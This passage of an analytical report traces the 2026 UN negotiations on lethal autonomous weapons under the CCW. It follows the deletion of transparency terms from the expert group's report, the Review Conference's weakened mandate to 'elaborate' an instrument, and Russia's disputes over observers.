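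In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had tried to bridge their differences by clarifying what the terms meant and required in this context. The draft omitted "explainable" but kept "predictable" and "traceable". It restored "adequately", but only before "reliable".

He also shortened the paragraph on incidents, which he said now contained only what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He cut the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The United Kingdom noticed that the sentence seemed to lack an object, because it no longer specified what the mechanisms should do about incidents.

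Many delegations, including Canada, Finland and Denmark, said they could accept the draft as it stood. But the concession on explainability did not satisfy the main critics. In the afternoon session (which also has a UN transcript), the United States said it preferred to delete the whole provision on the remaining terms but would work with the concepts if others insisted. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable". Turkey asked for a qualifier before "predictable" as well.

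Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Chile regretted the removal of explainability. Pakistan did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability, and Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could develop them. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, saw no solution at the meeting and set the paragraph aside for further work.

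In den Bosch also failed to get agreement on the verb in the incident paragraph. The United States, supported by Britain and South Korea, proposed replacing "must" with "need to". Russia wanted "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must". In den Bosch was ready to try "need to", but Russia would not agree.

### The closed session of 4 to 5 September

At the last open session, on Friday 4 September, Turkey put its understanding of the report on record because it would not be able to do so at the adoption. It said it was ready to join the consensus provided that the set of elements created no new legal obligations. It added that no one should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

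None of the provisions under debate had called for such sharing, but Turkey wanted to keep the text from being read that way later. Its statement still left room for a government to describe its review procedures, or even hand over the logs of a particular strike, since both can be done without revealing source code.

In den Bosch then suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to reconvene in another room at 7:30 p.m. This diplomatic device lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. In den Bosch therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September. The United Nations later cut the recording of the open session from 3 hours 14 minutes to 9 minutes. The transcript of the longer version contains only the opening remarks, Turkey's statement and the suspension,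 so the cut seems to have removed no other speeches.

The main source on the closed talks is a Washington Post article based on documents and three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency summary of that article, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations. The UN cameras were off, and civil society observers had been asked to leave.

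According to the Post, the two delegations removed the requirement that LAWS operate predictably and reliably. They also removed a provision on ethical considerations and another under which people would have reviewed AI-identified targets before an attack. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

Human Rights Watch's longer list of deletions includes all four terms and the references to the design and development of LAWS. Human Rights Watch also blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". That only partly explains the removal of explainability, which In den Bosch had already taken out on Thursday after India, Israel and China had objected to it too. For the other three terms, the open record shows that the United States and Israel favoured deletion on Thursday and that Russia had objected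 on Wednesday to any undefined use of "predictable" and "traceable". The account of Russia's part in the final deletion relies on the Post's sources.

A few days later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute (transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria named no one, but its account is consistent with the general picture. It still valued the common understanding that the GGE had reached.

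### What survived

The adopted report keeps a weaker form of transparency of the weapon. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This resembles the December 2025 text, which also provided for understanding without using any of the four terms. Human Rights Watch says the report also affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

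Legal reviews were still in the text on Friday afternoon, when Turkey said that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Human Rights Watch does not list the voluntary exchange of review practice or the paragraph on incidents among the deletions, and in den Bosch said that the report still contained measures on responsibility and accountability. But the incident paragraph had lost its references to investigation and reporting on Thursday, and no published account suggests that the closed session restored them.

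### An example: a strike on a civilian bus

The ICRC's August paper mentions a bus that carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to attack military vehicles along a road, and it hits this bus in the afternoon, when only civilians are on board. Neither the July draft nor the adopted report is binding, so the question is what a state would need to be able to show if it chose to follow each text.

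If an autonomous weapon struck a bus, the July draft would first require evidence from before the attack that the weapon identified and selected targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. Tests might show how often it confused buses with troop carriers. Traceability would require records connecting the strike with the sensor readings, the software and its data, and the people who set the target parameters. Explainability would require an account of why the weapon treated the bus as a target.

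The reason matters for accountability. Investigators would look at the weapon's design and testing if it had mistaken the shape of the bus for a military vehicle. If it had correctly recognized a bus that someone had put on a target list that morning, they would ask why nobody had updated the list. The state would also need an effective internal mechanism to investigate and report the incident. It would have to report the findings to its own authorities, but the draft gave the victims' government no right to see them.

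Under the adopted report, the state would need to show that its people could understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, and that they had exercised control and judgement. Test results and training manuals might be enough to show that they could understand the weapon, even if those documents could not explain this strike. If the weapon had kept no record of what it detected, the state would not have departed from any provision on traceability, because none remained in the text. The state would still have its duties under international humanitarian law, including any duty to investigate, but its investigators might be unable to establish why the weapon selected the bus.

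## The November 2026 Review Conference and the dispute over open meetings

The set of elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 was not binding, and turning it into an instrument required a new mandate from the CCW's parties. The parties met to decide on a mandate at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Most of them wanted to negotiate a treaty. But Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the week in a dispute about observers, and the parties did the main bargaining off camera.

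### How many states wanted negotiations

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) put the statement in writing. Forty-two High Contracting Parties, about a third of the total, supported it, as did two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand. The supporters included Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, India, China or the United Kingdom. The paper called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding.

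A year later Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the CCW's African parties. Ireland said that a majority of the parties had now called for negotiations, according to a United Nations transcript. The Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating a legal instrument, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate. France, Germany and Italy joined this call, but the United Kingdom did not.

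By the middle of the conference, the campaigners' count of states supporting a legally binding instrument had reached 98 (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Such totals depend on how one classifies states like Singapore. In September, Singapore told a preparatory meeting that it shared the aspiration for binding rules and promised to keep an open mind, but said a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in LAWS. Campaigners could fairly list Singapore as open to a protocol, although it was not asking for one.

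The largest figure comes from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All UN members can vote there, including many that have not joined the CCW. On 29 October 2026 it adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold writes the blog Spoiler Alert for Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which led to a report and informal consultations, but it would not support a call for negotiations.

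### What governments asked for in September

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions" and repeated that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria replied, in effect, that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything. It wanted the parties to negotiate a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". China favoured developing new rules for emerging technologies, but asked only that the mandate be mutually acceptable. The United Kingdom wanted a way forward that could "command broad support" and did not say whether it should lead to a treaty.

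India asked for enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". It also wanted states to use the GGE to discuss how they are implementing the Guiding Principles and the new elements at home, and to exchange best practices. This was more concrete than its 2024 reply, in which it called transparency measures critical without naming any. The United States similarly proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their IHL obligations when they use LAWS. It said these would inform the drafting of an instrument and serve as a "confidence building and transparency measure".

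Two governments that were not asking for a treaty made the clearest proposals for transparency between states. Both proposals were modest, since a government could take part by describing its policies without describing its weapons. Russia, Austria and the United Kingdom proposed nothing of this kind in their statements on LAWS. China supported exchanging information on policy and law enforcement, but it was speaking about the Convention as a whole.

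Supporters of a treaty were more concerned with the transparency of the weapons themselves. Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and Norway regretted that the GGE's report no longer mentioned traceability or predictability. Norway said that states "can and should" resolve such outstanding issues in the negotiations themselves. The choice of mandate would also determine these governments' chances of restoring the references lost in September.

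### The rival mandates

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, published a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 30 days of negotiations, split equally between 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the conference week, while about a dozen states supported the 2027 deadline.

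The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, as The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The American delegation had already asked in September for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It argued that an instrument would require more detailed work than the experts had done so far, for example on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it.

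Supporters of a treaty answered that they had been discussing the subject for more than ten years. Brazil said that merely continuing the GGE's mandate was unacceptable. Panama said that if the parties did continue it, they should cut the meetings to five days at most. The Red Cross delegate declared the old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

Britain, France and Germany held different positions in between. France said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work with everyone towards one that had consensus. It also listed remaining technical work, including the review of modified weapons and the practical side of accountability. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" without calling for a treaty. France and Germany had written a paper with Belgium and Singapore setting out the options, which Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand welcomed even though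 those three wanted a negotiating mandate. France and Germany then joined the 50-state call in October, which left Britain closer to the American position than they were.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's draft asked the parties to negotiate a protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening delegates had put the main provisions in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". "Consider and formulate" came from the GGE's 2023 mandate, so it would have sent the experts back to the kind of work they had just finished.

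Delegates had also qualified the instrument's purpose so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". IHL does not require states to publish their legal reviews and does not mention traceability, so an instrument that only codified existing law could leave both publication and traceability to national good practice.

On Friday afternoon a new proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting. Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "framework", then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then gave up the presumption that it would be one. At about 2 a.m. the text still included the word "negotiate"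 and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The session ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

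Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, which had gradually weakened the text earlier in the week. But only Russian objections appear in the account of the last hours. Most likely, both governments weakened the draft and only Russia held out against the final version of "negotiate".

### What the mandate settles

The mandate keeps the work in the CCW. In 2023 the parties asked the experts for elements of an instrument, and now the experts have to draft the instrument itself. They have two years, according to The Science Diplomat. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding or whether it will prohibit anything. It would become a protocol only if a later CCW meeting adopted it as one.

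The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called it "an empty agreement". The Swiss view is defensible, since nothing in the agreed wording rules out a protocol. Under Schialer's draft, the consensus rule would have given Russia and the United States the same veto over binding rules that Løvold complains they have now.

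The treaty's supporters lost an agreed aim. Under Schialer's draft, governments would have asked the experts to write a protocol, so a government that blocked it in 2028 would have been rejecting what it had requested. The adopted mandate allows that government to say it never agreed to more than a non-binding text.

The agreed wording does not mention any form of transparency. The experts can return to traceability, the investigation of incidents and the exchange of legal reviews, but any party can again keep any of these out of the text.

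Some supporters of a negotiating mandate may now turn to other forums. Shortly before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process inspired by the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. South Africa, which like Norway wanted a negotiating mandate, had warned in September that moving to other forums would deepen divisions.

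### Russia's objections to observers, 2023 to 2025

The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the EU has often used its speaking time in recent years to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers at the parties' annual meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes the unprecedented result, in which the parties met informally throughout and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors. That outcome included the mandate for the rolling text.

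The dispute returned in November 2024 and took up almost the whole first day. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would let observers attend and submit papers, but would let each speak only once, informally and in a "nonpoliticized manner", after states had finished discussing every substantive item. Austria, Canada, Germany, Japan, Peru and the United States were among the states that rejected these terms. Austria said that states could already raise a point of order against a political speech, and recalled that the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations had helped to create the CCW. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. The parties could not agree and again met informally.

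Russia explained its reasons in a November 2025 statement, *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*. It said that Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which covers observer organisations, was extremely vague and gave them no automatic right to speak in formal sessions. Russia wanted these organisations to contribute expertise and not politicise the discussion. It added that its arrangement would save time.

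States are entitled to decide when others may address their meetings, but the restrictions Russia seeks would do little to spare it the criticism it complains about. All 27 members of the European Union are parties to the CCW and can criticize Russia from their own seats, as a group of 46 states did in a joint statement in 2024. The Red Cross and campaign groups have no other way to speak and would lose most of their part in the debate.

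In November 2025 the annual conference on the CCW's mines protocol could not agree on its agenda or rules, according to a United Nations report. The CCW's parties held their own annual meeting two days after Russia's statement. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that they had planned three days and met for 31 minutes. The meeting's president, from Uganda, had accepted the post on the understanding that the session would be short and for administrative decisions. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. A draft report by the United Nations (2025) states that the format set no precedent. Varella thought such disputes also explained why nobody seemed willing to preside over the Review Conference. It was the Non-Aligned Movement's turn to preside, but it did not present a candidate, and Switzerland took the post in June 2026.

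### The blocked agenda of November 2026

A temporary arrangement applied at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. Because the meeting was technical, Russia agreed that observers could speak if they kept to their areas of expertise and did not accuse any state. Russia said the decision to confirm the rules would otherwise be "null and void". The United Nations transcript shows that Thöni took note of these remarks and confirmed the rules without adopting the conditions. The UN broadcast the meeting live in six languages, and the Red Cross and several other organisations spoke after states had finished.

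Russia asked for further restrictions on observers on 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings on two of the CCW's protocols. It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and an assurance that the whole segment "will be stopped" if any party reported a breach. It accused the European Union of having "continued to abuse its status as an observer". Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that the conditions would take powers from the president, and the United Kingdom complained that putting observers last suggested they had nothing to contribute. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda.

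Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on its opening day, 16 November. The talks moved off camera, so there is no public recording of the bargaining over "negotiate" and "protocol", and the account of who objected to what relies largely on what delegates told Løvold.

Opponents of a treaty were not the only ones to meet in private. Schialer and Thöni had held closed consultations on the draft mandate since 28 October, and diplomats generally find it easier to make concessions when they are not being filmed. States also split differently over observers than over a treaty. The United States rejected Russia's conditions in 2024 and criticized them again in November 2026, two weeks after voting with Russia against negotiations. In September it had praised the Red Cross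 and civil society for bringing "important perspectives" to the talks, days after its diplomats helped rewrite the GGE's report without observers present.
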